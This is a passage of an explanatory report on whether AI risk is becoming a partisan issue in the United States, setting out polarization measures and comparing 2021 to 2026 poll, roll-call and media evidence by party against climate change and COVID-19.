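# Is AI Risk Becoming a Partisan Issue in the United States? Polls, Votes, Media and Coalitions, 2024 to 2026

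## What it means for an issue to become partisan, and how it is measured

An issue is partisan when you can predict a person's view of it fairly well from their party. Climate change and abortion are partisan issues in the United States today, but they didn't start that way. In the 1970s Republicans were slightly less opposed to abortion than Democrats, and as late as 1997 supporters of the two parties gave nearly the same answers about global warming.

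Artificial intelligence (AI) is a relatively new subject in American politics. People argue about risks ranging from lost jobs and fraud to very capable systems escaping human control, and much of the debate is about how far government should restrict the companies that build AI. Between 2024 and 2026 that question reached Congress, the state legislatures and election campaigns. Early on, the parties agreed on a good deal. State AI bills often drew votes from both, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposal that would have blocked most state and local AI regulation for ten years. On other issues the parties have agreed at first and later divided, and political scientists have developed ways to track this change as it happens.

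### Divided, sorted and polarized publics

Imagine a public of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans in which 50 members of each party support a proposal. The public is divided, but the division is unrelated to party. If some years later the supporters are 80 Democrats and 20 Republicans, the public is still split 100 to 100, but it has sorted, meaning that opinion now aligns more closely with party. Sorting can happen without anyone changing their mind about the proposal, because supporters may have moved into the Democratic party and opponents out of it. A public polarizes, in the strict sense, when people move from moderate positions to extreme ones, so that mild supporters and mild opponents become fierce ones.

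The sociologists DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have American's Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, made these distinctions measurable. They separated four things that people tend to run together:

- **Dispersion** is the spread of opinion across the whole public. Its measure is the variance, the average squared distance of individual answers from the mean answer.
- **Bimodality** is the clustering of people into two camps with few in between. Its measure is kurtosis, k = (1/N) Σ(x − m)⁴/s⁴ − 3, where m is the mean and s the standard deviation. A bell-shaped distribution scores 0, and the score falls towards −2 as opinion splits into two camps.
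- **Constraint** is the degree to which a person's view on one issue predicts the same person's view on another.
- **Consolidation** is the degree to which opinion follows group membership, such as race, religion or party.

Lasting political camps depend on constraint, as a thought experiment in the article illustrates. If everyone held extreme views but chose each one by tossing a coin, opinion on any single issue would look as polarized as it could be. But people who agreed on one issue would often disagree on the next, so no lasting camps could form.

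DiMaggio and his co-authors applied these measures to about twenty years of answers from two large national surveys. They found little of the "culture war" that commentators of the time described. Opinion on women's roles, racial integration and crime had converged. Abortion was the only issue that polarized on dispersion, bimodality and constraint together, and the variance on their abortion scale rose from 5.19 in 1977 to 5.96 in 1994. Differences between the old and the young, and between college graduates and people with less schooling, mostly shrank or held steady, but Democrats and Republicans moved apart on ten of the eighteen opinion measures. Even on those, the two parties usually moved in the same direction at different speeds, so a widening gap does not by itself mean that the parties are moving in opposite directions.

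Evans, in *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, repeated the analysis with newer surveys and again found little general polarization. Baldassarri and Gelman, in *Partisans without constraint* (2007), concluded that Americans' attitudes had become no more variable over two or three decades, while the electorate had become more partisan. In *The Partisan Sort* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Levendusky argues that most voters responded to the growing distance between politicians in Washington by sorting, or matching their party to their ideology, and that only a small minority became more extreme. There was plenty of room for sorting because both parties had strong liberal and conservative wings in the 1970s.

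Issue polarization is the usual term for the two parties' positions on an issue moving apart, toward opposite sides. It differs from dispersion, which concerns the public as a whole rather than the parties. A wider gap between the parties is not enough. If support for a rule rises from 90% to 95% among Democrats and falls from 80% to 65% among Republicans, the gap grows from 10 points to 30, but large majorities of both parties still want the rule.

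### How an issue acquires party sides

*On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) gives the standard account. Carmines and Stimson argue that most issues lie dormant and interest only specialists, but occasionally one becomes so contentious and lasting that it changes what the parties stand for. They call this process issue evolution and say it happens in a fixed order. First, politicians of the two parties take different positions. Voters then notice the difference, and those who care about the issue come to like one party more and the other less. Over time, opinions on the issue align with party across the electorate.

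Their test case was racial desegregation. They scored roll-call votes on it in both houses of Congress from 1945 to 1980 and, for each year, subtracted the Republican average from the Democratic one. At the start, the Republicans were the more liberal party on race. The Senate difference began to move sharply in 1959, after liberal Democrats had taken the seats of many racially liberal northern Republicans, and by 1980 the Democrats were the more liberal party. Voters shifted later than Congress. In a 1960 national survey on which party was more likely to secure fair treatment for Black Americans in jobs and housing, 22.7% named the Democrats, 21.3% named the Republicans, and 55.9% saw no difference. The first clear movement among party supporters came in 1963, and the statistical model fitted best when they lagged the Senate by four years and the House by two. Once the model included voters'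 feelings towards the parties, the roll-call votes had no separate effect, as one would expect if politicians influence voters through those feelings.

The case is persuasive, but the evidence is limited in places. It covers one issue, and most of its yearly series comes from fifteen surveys, with assumptions filling in the years between them. Carmines and Stimson argue that leaders act first, but that voters ignore most of the many signals leaders send, and nobody can predict which ones voters will respond to.

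Other issues have followed a similar course. In *Abortion*, Adams applied the same model to abortion and argued that the issue had transformed both parties. On the environment, the sociologist Riley Dunlap described a modest difference between the parties' votes in Congress from 1970, which became noticeable after Republicans won the House in 1994. In *Climate-Change Views* (2008), Dunlap wrote that public support for more environmental spending was typically only about 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans until the mid-1990s, and that the gap began to widen late in that decade. He thought voters were probably following cues from party leaders and commentators.

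In a rival account, the public moves first. A political scientist interviewed by the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, pointed out that abortion entered both parties' platforms in 1976 in mild wording that differed very little, and that ordinary people's views on such issues already clustered together before party leaders lined up. The two accounts are partly compatible, because existing clusters of opinion may help explain which of the politicians' many signals the public takes up. But timing alone cannot establish whether politicians or the public lead, since politicians who act early may be responding to shifts they already see among their voters.

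Experiments avoid that difficulty by randomly choosing who receives an elite cue, which is a signal from a party leader or a trusted outlet about what people like oneself think. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus ran two such experiments for *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), one on offshore oil and gas drilling and the other on the DREAM Act, a bill to give legal status to some immigrants who had arrived as children. Participants read arguments for and against the proposal. In some versions, one side had a strong argument and the other a weak one, based on earlier testing. Some participants also read which party favored the proposal, and that the parties were either close together, with members of each on both sides, or far apart and internally united.

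When the text didn't mention the parties, or described them as close together, people tended to side with the stronger argument, even against their own party's position. When it described the parties as far apart, they followed their party even if its argument was weaker, and they were more confident in their resulting opinions. An experiment like this measures reactions to a few sentences on one occasion, while real voters hear many conflicting cues over years. But it does show that the appearance of a party fight can change opinion even when the merits of the policy stay the same.

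### The indicators

The simplest indicator is the **partisan gap**, the percentage of Democrats giving an answer minus the percentage of Republicans giving it. The sign is worth keeping because it shows which party's percentage is higher. On abortion, the parties' supporters switched places in the mid-1980s, but the unsigned gap would show only a small difference shrinking and then growing again.

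Every gap carries a margin of error, which is larger than the one pollsters print at the foot of a poll, because it rests on two subgroups and the errors of both count. At the usual 95% level of confidence it is

margin = 1.96 × √( deff × [ pD(1 − pD)/nD + pR(1 − pR)/nR ] )

where pD and pR are the two parties' shares, written as decimals, and nD and nR the numbers of Democrats and Republicans who answered. The term deff is the design effect. Pollsters weight their respondents so that the sample resembles the population, and weighting makes the results less precise, as if fewer people had answered. A poll that The Washington Post (2020) conducted with the University of Maryland gives an idea of the size. It reached 1,013 adults and had a margin of 3.5 points with the design effect included. The textbook formula for a simple random sample of that size gives 3.1. The difference implies a design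 effect of about 1.3, so those 1,013 interviews carried about as much information as 780 would have done in an unweighted sample.

For a typical national poll, Gallup (2020) interviewed 1,034 adults in June 2020, including about 325 Democrats and 259 Republicans after weighting. If 60% of those Democrats and 50% of those Republicans agreed with a statement, the gap would be 10 points. With a design effect of 1.3, its margin of error would be about 9 points either way, so the true gap could be almost zero or nearly 20 points. Comparing two polls is harder because both have sampling error. Between two polls of this size, a gap has to change by about 13 points before sampling error becomes an unlikely explanation. Quadrupling both samples would halve that threshold. A headline that a gap has "doubled from 5 points to 10" therefore usually describes a change too small for a single pair of ordinary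 polls to detect.

Pollsters also differ in whom they count as a party's supporters. Many independents say they lean toward a party. Pew Research Center groups these leaners with the party, while Gallup's figures on climate keep independents as a separate group. The partisan gaps the two pollsters report are therefore between somewhat different sets of people, and only readings from the same series can show a trend.

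**Roll calls.** A party-unity vote is a roll call in which most Democrats vote against most Republicans. The index of party likeness, which the sociologist Stuart Rice devised in the 1920s, is more finely graded:

likeness = 100 − |percentage of Democrats voting yes − percentage of Republicans voting yes|

A score of 100 means the parties voted in identical proportions, and 0 means every Democrat voted one way and every Republican the other.

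In a hypothetical state house, 40 Democrats and 60 Republicans vote on a bill to require safety tests for AI models. Democrats vote 36 to 4 in favor (90% yes) and Republicans vote 36 to 24 against (40% yes), so the bill passes 60 to 40. This is a party-unity vote because most Democrats voted against most Republicans, and its likeness score is 100 − (90 − 40) = 50. If seven Republicans switched from no to yes, their party would split 31 to 29 in favor (51.7% yes), and the likeness score would rise to about 62. The vote would no longer be a party-unity vote, although almost half the Republicans would still oppose the bill. Because such a small shift can change whether a vote counts as a party-unity vote, there is good reason to compute both figures.

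Neither figure shows why members voted as they did. A senator may vote to remove a provision because they oppose its substance, object to its drafting, or see that the outcome is already certain. Leaders also choose which bills reach the floor, so a bill that splits the parties badly may never get a roll-call vote.

**Cross-party cosponsorship** is the share of a bill's cosponsors who belong to the party opposite the sponsor's. A Democrat's bill with six Democratic and four Republican cosponsors scores 40%. Many bills die without a vote, and for those the list of cosponsors is often the best evidence available. Under some counts, a bill is bipartisan if it has even one cosponsor from the other party. The share is more informative than that label, because members risk little by signing and a sponsor can recruit a single ally from the other party for show.

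Political scientists use the term **issue ownership** when voters believe one party handles an issue better than the other. The measure is the percentage of voters who name the Democrats minus the percentage who name the Republicans, read together with the share who name neither. The 1960 survey question about fair treatment comes close to this form. The Democrats led by 1.4 percentage points, but more than half of voters saw no difference between the parties, so neither party owned the issue. A party can own an issue even when the partisan gap on it is small. Nearly everyone wants less crime, for instance, but voters can still trust one party more to reduce it.

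Voters get cues partly from news coverage, which can be compared across outlets by attention and framing. Attention is the share of an outlet's stories that concern the topic. Framing is the share of those stories that present it in a particular way, such as a danger or a race with China. The partisan difference in each is the figure for left-leaning outlets minus the figure for right-leaning ones, over the same period and under the same coding rules. Attention is easy to count by keyword, but the result is easy to misinterpret because two outlets can give a subject equal space and take opposite positions on it. Measuring framing therefore requires someone to read the stories, or a sample of them.

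### Climate change and COVID-19 as yardsticks

A gap of +15 means little on its own. Climate change offers a scale, because Gallup has asked the same question about it since 1997: when will the effects of global warming begin? The table shows the percentages answering that they have already begun. The readings to 2016 are from Dunlap, McCright and Yarosh (2016), in *The Political Divide on Climate Change*, and the latest, from March 2026, is from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.*

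| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | +4 | 48% |
| 2001 | 61% | 49% | +12 | 54% |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | +34 | 61% |
| 2010 | 70% | 29% | +41 | 50% |
| 2012 | 65% | 40% | +25 | 52% |
| 2016 | 75% | 41% | +34 | 59% |
| 2026 | 82% | 28% | +54 | 61% |

*Partisan Gap on Global Warming Grows* (Dunlap, 2008), an earlier article on the same series, put the 1997 figures at 46% and 47%, a gap of −1. On either count, the parties started level and moved about 35 points apart over eleven years. But the gap dropped by 16 points between 2010 and 2012, only a little more than chance could produce with samples of this size. It would have been wrong to conclude from that drop that the climate divide was over.

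The last column of the table is a clear example of sorting. In both 2008 and 2026, 61% of adults thought the effects of warming had begun, but the gap between the parties grew by 20 points between those years. Opinion on the cause of warming shows the same pattern over a longer period. In 2001, majorities of both parties, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans, blamed human activity. By 2026 the figures were 90% and 28%, a gap of 62 points, with the party majorities on opposite sides.

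Polling on climate policy is a closer comparison for questions about whether government is doing enough to regulate AI, because it uses questions of much the same form. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans, counting leaners with each party, thought the federal government was doing too little about climate change. The gap, +56 points, has been at least 51 points since Pew first asked in 2018.

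COVID-19 shows how quickly an issue can divide the parties. In February 2020, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to worry about exposure to the virus. By mid-March, Gallup found that 73% of Democrats and 42% of Republicans were worried, a 31-point gap after roughly a month. The partisan gap on climate change took about a decade to grow as large. In a mid-March Pew survey, 59% of Democrats and 33% of Republicans called the outbreak a major threat to the health of the population, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Democrats more worried than Republicans about virus, but all concerned*. By July the figures were 85% and 46%, according to Pew Research Center's *Weekly Roundup* (2020), so the gap had grown from 26 to 39 points while concern rose in both parties.

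The virus's earlier arrival in Democratic states cannot fully explain the partisan gap in worry, because Gallup found Democrats more worried than Republicans even within New York and New Jersey, the two Democratic states hit hardest. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* examined 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 by members of the three main national parties in Canada's Parliament, from January to late March 2020. Members of all three urged social distancing and handwashing in roughly equal proportions, and none called the concern overblown. The virus evidently did not have to divide people by party. The contrast with the United States fits the theory of elite cues, but the two countries differ in too many ways for it to prove the theory.

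During the pandemic, Democrats and Republicans also disagreed on some questions and largely agreed on others. The same July Pew Research Center survey that found a 39-point gap over the threat to health found a 4-point gap over the threat to the economy, which 88% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans considered major. The same may be true of AI, so questions about jobs and about regulation need to be read separately.

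### Five tests for AI

If Carmines and Stimson are right about the order of events, politicians' votes and statements on AI should divide by party before public opinion does. A small partisan gap in the polls would then offer little reassurance if roll-call votes were already splitting, and the public can follow very quickly, as it did with COVID-19. Judging whether AI is becoming partisan requires evidence on five questions.

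1. **Is the gap large beside known partisan issues?** Gaps above +50, or below −50, would put AI alongside climate change today. A gap of about 10 points is closer to environmental spending in the 1970s and 1980s, when that was a fairly ordinary difference between the parties.
2. **Is it growing on identical wording?** The comparison needs the same question from the same pollster, with leaners treated the same way, and a change larger than the margin of error for two polls. Several readings in a row are much better than two.
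3. **Do party majorities stand on opposite sides?** A gap of 30 points between 95% and 65% leaves room for a law that both parties' voters want. The same gap between 65% and 35% does not.
4. **Do roll calls split by party?** Party-unity votes and low likeness scores on AI bills would indicate a split, especially if they recur across several states or several kinds of bill. For bills that never reach a vote, cosponsors have to serve.
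5. **Do voters assign the issue to one party?** A clear lead for either party on handling AI, together with a shrinking share who see no difference, would mean that voters had begun to notice sides. In 1960, with civil rights votes in the Senate already shifting, most of them had not.

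## Fear of AI: what repeated surveys show by party

Since November 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The wording has hardly changed, so the results can be compared over time. Pew Research Center (2026) notes one exception: the 2021 question described AI as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognizing speech. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37% that year and 38% in December 2022, after Pew had dropped the description, so the change in wording probably made little difference. The share reached 52% by August 2023, eight months after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

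Results by party changed more from survey to survey than the overall result did. The table uses data from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025), which groups people who lean toward a party with that party.

| Survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | about 45% | about −14 |
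| July–August 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | +1 |

The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate. Tech Brew (2025) reported that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned in both 2021 and 2023. The 2023 gap was actually 13 points, so the 15-point figure is only rough. The 2021 total supports a similar estimate. Democrats were at 31% and all adults at 37%, so if the parties were roughly equal in size, Republicans must have been in the low or middle 40s.

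Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by about 15 points in both parties, and the gap between them hardly changed. The parties converged only between 2023 and 2025, when concern rose 5 points among Democrats and fell 9 among Republicans. Pew interviewed 11,201 adults in 2023, according to Campus Technology's *Pew Research* (2023), and 5,023 in 2025. With samples that large, sampling error is unlikely to change the gap by more than about 4 points, so it cannot explain a 14-point change.

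### Consensus, or two lines crossing?

Tech Brew called the 2025 result a rare consensus, which is a fair description of that month. The parties also matched on the other answers, with about one in ten people in each party more excited than concerned. Concern about AI was more partisan on this question in 2023 than in 2025.

The two parties were level when Pew asked, but they were moving in opposite directions, whereas a consensus normally forms when people move toward a shared view. The public as a whole barely moved, from 52% to 50%. On climate change, the total also stayed flat while the parties shifted, but there they were moving apart. Abortion may be the closer precedent, since the parties' supporters passed each other on that issue in the 1980s and then kept moving apart.

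One possible reason for the crossing is the change of president, which has little to do with AI. The 2021 and 2023 surveys took place under Joe Biden and the 2025 survey under Donald Trump, and people tend to worry less about where things are going when their own party holds the White House. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI also rose among Republicans and fell among Democrats after 2024. If the presidency is the cause, the lines should cross back under the next Democratic president. Pew's August 2024 figure of 51% is an overall total, so it doesn't show whether Republican concern had begun to fall before the election.

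Age is another possible explanation. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025, concern rose from 42% to 47% among adults under 30 and fell from 59% to 52% among those aged 50 to 64. Younger voters lean Democratic, so these trends would push the parties in the observed directions, but only slightly. If adults under 30 made up ten percentage points more of the Democratic group than of the Republican one, and people aged 50 to 64 ten points less, the age trends would have moved the partisan gap by just over 1 point of the 14.

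If both parties had continued to change at the same rate for another year, the gap would have reached +8 or +9 by June 2026. The total for that month, 52%, is consistent with either that gap or no gap, and McClain and Park broke it down by age rather than party. On other questions from 2026, Democrats were more worried than Republicans. In February, Gottfried and colleagues found that 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years. For the effect on themselves personally, the figures were 33% and 29%. Pew surveyed 2,618 Democrats and 2,297 Republicans, so each gap has a margin of error of about 3 points. The 6-point gap is therefore fairly secure, while the 4-point gap only just exceeds the margin.

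In an April poll of 1,001 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found that 61% of Democrats and 64% of independents had an unfavorable view of AI, and named both among the most pessimistic groups. Pew's results may understate the difference between the parties because its questions have a middle answer. Asked about AI's effect on society, 31% of adults chose "equally positive and negative" and another 13% were not sure. On the concern question, 37% chose the middle answer in 2026. Some of those people may lean one way or the other along party lines, in which case the near-zero gap of 2025 hides a difference. A question without a middle answer would reveal such a difference, but it could also make a weak preference look like a firm position.

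### Whether AI is moving too fast

The gap between Democrats and Republicans who think AI is advancing too quickly was 5 points in one 2026 poll and 22 points in another less than four months later. This may not show a trend, because different organizations ran the polls and their questions were similar but not identical. YouGov, which surveys a panel of online volunteers, found between May 29 and June 1 that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The Associated Press-NORC Center (AP-NORC), a partnership between the news agency and a research institute at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults on September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the results as 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

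Chance alone is unlikely to explain the 17-point difference between the party gaps in the AP-NORC and YouGov polls. AP-NORC's margin of error for all adults, 2.9 points, implies a design effect of about 1.9. If each party made up roughly two-fifths of that sample, the margin of error on AP-NORC's 22-point gap is about 6 points. If YouGov interviewed around 1,500 people, as is usual for its weekly polls, the margin on its gap is about 7 points. The gaps would need to differ by more than 9 or 10 points to stand out from sampling error.

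The pollsters offered different answer choices, however. Gottfried and colleagues had also asked about pace in February, and the totals from the three polls can be set side by side.

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Unsure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May–June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| Labow, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

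Almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll picked one of the three substantive answers, whereas about one in eight of YouGov's respondents did not. Leaving out YouGov's undecided respondents makes the two polls more comparable. Among Democrats, the share saying "too fast" then rises from 71% to about 77%, almost exactly what AP-NORC found. Among Republicans, it rises from 66% to about 69%, which is 15 points above AP-NORC's figure. The answer options can therefore account for the whole difference among Democrats, but adjusting for them makes the difference among Republicans larger and harder to explain.

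Counting leaners differently doesn't explain much of the gap either. YouGov reports independents separately, and 59% of them said AI was advancing too quickly. Even if a third of an enlarged Republican group were independents who gave that answer at the same rate, the group's figure would be about 64%, still well above 54%.

The wording of the question may matter more. AP-NORC asked about the development of AI in the United States, which may remind some Republicans of the rivalry with China, a higher priority for them than for Democrats. The larger share answering "too slow" would fit that. The two polls' results also differ by age. In YouGov's, adults under 45 were more likely than older people to find the pace about right (28% against 18%), while AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried than those over 60. The age brackets are not the same, but the contrast suggests that the polls differ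 in their samples or wording and not only in their dates. When YouGov asked a similar question three weeks earlier, 71% of all adults answered "too fast", 6 points more than in the later poll.

Still, there are reasons to think that some Republicans changed their minds over the summer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), a news report on the AP-NORC poll, describes leaders of AI companies calling for a slowdown and President Trump opposing one because China might gain the advantage. Republicans who heard both had a clear cue from their own party's leader. In experiments by Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus, such cues moved opinion most when the parties appeared far apart, but many voters probably did not yet see the parties as far apart on AI in September 2026.

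The widening is plausible but not established, because no pollster asked the same question in both spring and autumn and published the answers by party. If the +22 gap is accurate, it falls between the partisan gaps on climate change in 2001 and 2008. About half of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast, so the parties were not on opposite sides.

### Catastrophe and human control

A person can dislike AI in daily life without believing that it might escape control or kill people, and the party pattern may differ between the two fears. In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, said keeping AI under human control should be extremely or very important in the government's approach to AI. The parties also agreed on protecting American workers, which about as many adults rated that highly, and on promoting technological innovation,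 which only about half did. Democrats placed more importance on the environment, and Republicans on economic growth and competition with other countries.

The agreement on human control is real, but it is about an aim that hardly anyone opposes. Someone can call losing control of AI very important to avoid while thinking it unlikely, and people who share the aim can still disagree about whether to regulate AI or slow its development.

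The level of alarm about the danger itself varies widely with the wording of the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found 73% of adults very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. Only 53% in the same poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. People can easily be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen, and the numbers drop when they have to make a prediction. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and just 6% named AI as a top-two issue. In YouGov's late May poll, 22% agreed that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on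 Earth will die, and 50% disagreed.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or AI agents doing harm on their own, and 52% chose humans while 33% chose AI agents. Still, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people.

Those results are for the whole public. The nearest comparison by party comes from a 2026 YouGov survey, in which 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology, not necessarily AI, would cause the end of the human race. For AI specifically, the comparison over time is by ideology rather than party. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals, and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Liberals went from being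 3 points less worried than conservatives to 17 points more worried.

This is stronger evidence of a divide than the two polls on pace, because one pollster tracked the same fear over time. The pattern also differs from Pew's series, where most of the change after 2023 came from Republicans becoming less concerned. On extinction, liberals' views changed while conservatives' stayed the same. Because many Democrats call themselves moderate, the gap between Democrats and Republicans is probably smaller than the 17 points between liberals and conservatives. Concern was already common in April 2023, when YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about the possibility that AI would end the human race and 46% said they were very or somewhat concerned.

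### Using AI at work and expecting to lose work to it

Different experiences of AI might explain why Democrats and Republicans feel differently about it. The economists Bloom and Makridis (2026) tested this in *The Politics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, using the Gallup Workforce Panel, a recurring survey of American workers. In the first quarter of 2026, 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently at work, and Democrats also used it for a wider range of tasks.

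Differences in education explain most of that 5-point gap. When Bloom and Makridis compared Democrats and Republicans with the same level of schooling, the gap became too small to distinguish from zero. When they also compared people within the same occupations and industries, Republicans were, if anything, the heavier users. Democrats more often hold jobs that AI can help with, in organizations that encourage its use. Party itself seems to have little to do with whether somebody uses AI at work.

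Expectations about job loss did not follow this pattern. Through 2025, Bloom and Makridis found no statistically significant difference between the parties in how likely workers thought they were to lose their jobs to AI. By the first quarter of 2026, a gap of 4.2 percentage points had appeared, and differences in education and occupation did not account for it. The gap is small, and one quarter does not establish a trend, but the theory of issue evolution would predict this kind of change, in which people in similar circumstances start to expect different things depending on their party.

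Democrats were also more worried than Republicans in an Axios-Harris poll that The Washington Times (2026) reported in May, with 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expecting AI to harm their career opportunities and wages. Those figures are for each party as a whole, so part of the 8-point gap may arise because more Democrats work in occupations exposed to AI. Harm to a career or wages is also much broader than job loss.

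Expectations of job losses have risen across the public. McClain and Park found that 71% of adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Even when worry rises this broadly, a partisan gap can open because it grows faster among Democrats than among Republicans, as happened on most of the issues where DiMaggio and his co-authors saw the parties separate.

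## Support for regulating or slowing AI, by party

People who share a worry about AI can still disagree about what government should do. The best measure of that disagreement is in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, because it covers two surveys of largely the same people. The center interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026 and 1,320 in June and July, and 1,241 took part both times. Its party groups include independents who lean toward that party.

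| Answer | Democrats, spring → summer | Republicans, spring → summer | Partisan gap, spring → summer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 77% → 80% | 53% → 58% | +24 → +22 |
| Opposes new data centers in own area | 57% → 69% | 39% → 54% | +18 → +15 |
| Expects AI's impact on the US to be negative | 45% → 41% | 38% → 36% | +7 → +5 |

The regulation gap is large, but it is less than half the +56 gap on Pew's similar question about climate change. The parties also lean in the same direction, with only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans in the summer survey saying the government had done too much. The disagreement is mostly between people who want more regulation and people who think the present amount is about right (31% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats).

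Republicans expect nearly as much harm from AI as Democrats do, but they are more willing to accept what the government has done about it. Some probably dislike regulation in general. Others may be defending their own party, since "the government" in 2026 meant the Trump administration. The question doesn't distinguish between these motives. The parties differed less over which level of government should act. In spring, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to lead on regulating AI, while 15% of each party preferred the states and many people had no opinion.

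The fall in the regulation gap from 24 points to 22 is too small to mean anything. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67 for its summer survey. If that figure also holds for the spring survey and for each party separately, the margin of error on the spring gap is

1.96 × √( 1.67 × [0.77 × 0.23/654 + 0.53 × 0.47/510] ) = 0.070, or 7.0 points.

The 654 and 510 are the numbers of Democrats and Republicans in the spring sample. The same calculation for the summer, with 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans, gives a margin of 6.8 points. Because the two surveys are independent, the margin for the change in the gap is √(7.0² + 6.8²), or about 10 points. With that margin, the true gap could have grown by as much as 8 points between spring and summer, or shrunk by as much as 12.

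That margin is somewhat too wide because the surveys were not independent. Most people answered both, and someone who gave an unusual answer in March was likely to repeat it in July. By the center's figures, the share of all adults saying "too little" rose by 2.5 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +7.2). Among people who answered both surveys, it rose by 3.4 points, and the interval (−0.3 to +7.1) was about a fifth narrower. If the margin on the gap narrowed by the same proportion, it would be about 8 points, still four times the observed change.

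The two surveys rule out a sudden split like the one COVID-19 produced, but detecting a slower one takes larger samples. Ipsos (2026), which interviewed 4,531 adults in June, has margins of error of 2.7 points for Democrats and 2.6 for Republicans, about half those in the Annenberg sample. Two polls of that size could detect a change of little more than 5 points in the gap between the parties.

Measured Republican support for more regulation also rose, from 53% in spring to 58% in summer. The spring figure had a margin of error of nearly 6 points, so it might not have been a majority, but the summer figure almost certainly was.

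### Data centers

Opinion on data centers, the large computing facilities that run AI, did change. Opposition to new ones nearby rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, with margins of error of about 7 and 8 points. Strong opposition rose from 37% to 54% among Democrats and from 24% to 36% among Republicans. Total opposition also rose by 12.5 points among people whom the Annenberg Public Policy Center interviewed twice, so individuals changed their minds.

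Republican opposition grew this much while Trump was promoting data centers as essential to American competitiveness, which suggests that Republican voters weren't simply following their party's leader. A data center can bring noise and higher electricity bills to everyone who lives nearby, and that may matter more to voters than Trump's support. The gap between the parties stayed about the same, and the 3-point change is again well within the margin of error.

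Figures this close can also shift with small changes in who counts as a Republican. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), an earlier release of the spring results, grouped respondents by party slightly differently and put Republican opposition to data centers at 38% rather than 39%.

By October the parties looked further apart, though on a different question. Reuters and Ipsos asked registered voters whether they supported limits on building data centers. According to a Taiwanese account of the poll, 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), 69% of Democrats, 55% of independents and 43% of Republicans did, a 26-point gap between Democrats and Republicans. The Democratic figure is the same as in the summer Annenberg survey, and the Republican figure is 11 points lower. The difference need not mean that opinions had changed, because a Republican may dislike the idea of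 a data center nearby without wanting government to restrict construction elsewhere. Later that month, ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported majority opposition to more data centers among the public as a whole.

### Safety or staying ahead of China

Caution about AI is popular in both parties when the poll question includes no explicit downside. *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025) reported that 8 in 10 registered voters favored developing AI carefully to manage potential risks to the country, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group chose caution, though Democrats did so more often than Republicans. The question included competition with China as a reason to hurry, but not the possibility that caution could mean losing the lead.

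Two polls in September 2026 also found majorities putting AI safety ahead of competing priorities. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, 73% said it was more important for the United States to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, while 23% said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world (Lange 2026, *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety over innovation as the priority, a gap of 7 points.

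The news organization Politico asked about a more drastic step and found less agreement. It compared people by their 2024 vote, which is close to party but leaves out nonvoters. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, gives the figures from its September poll of more than 2,000 adults:

| Politico, September 2026 | Harris voters | Trump voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
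| At least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 70% | 60% | +10 |
| Development should pause | 58% | 44% | +14 |
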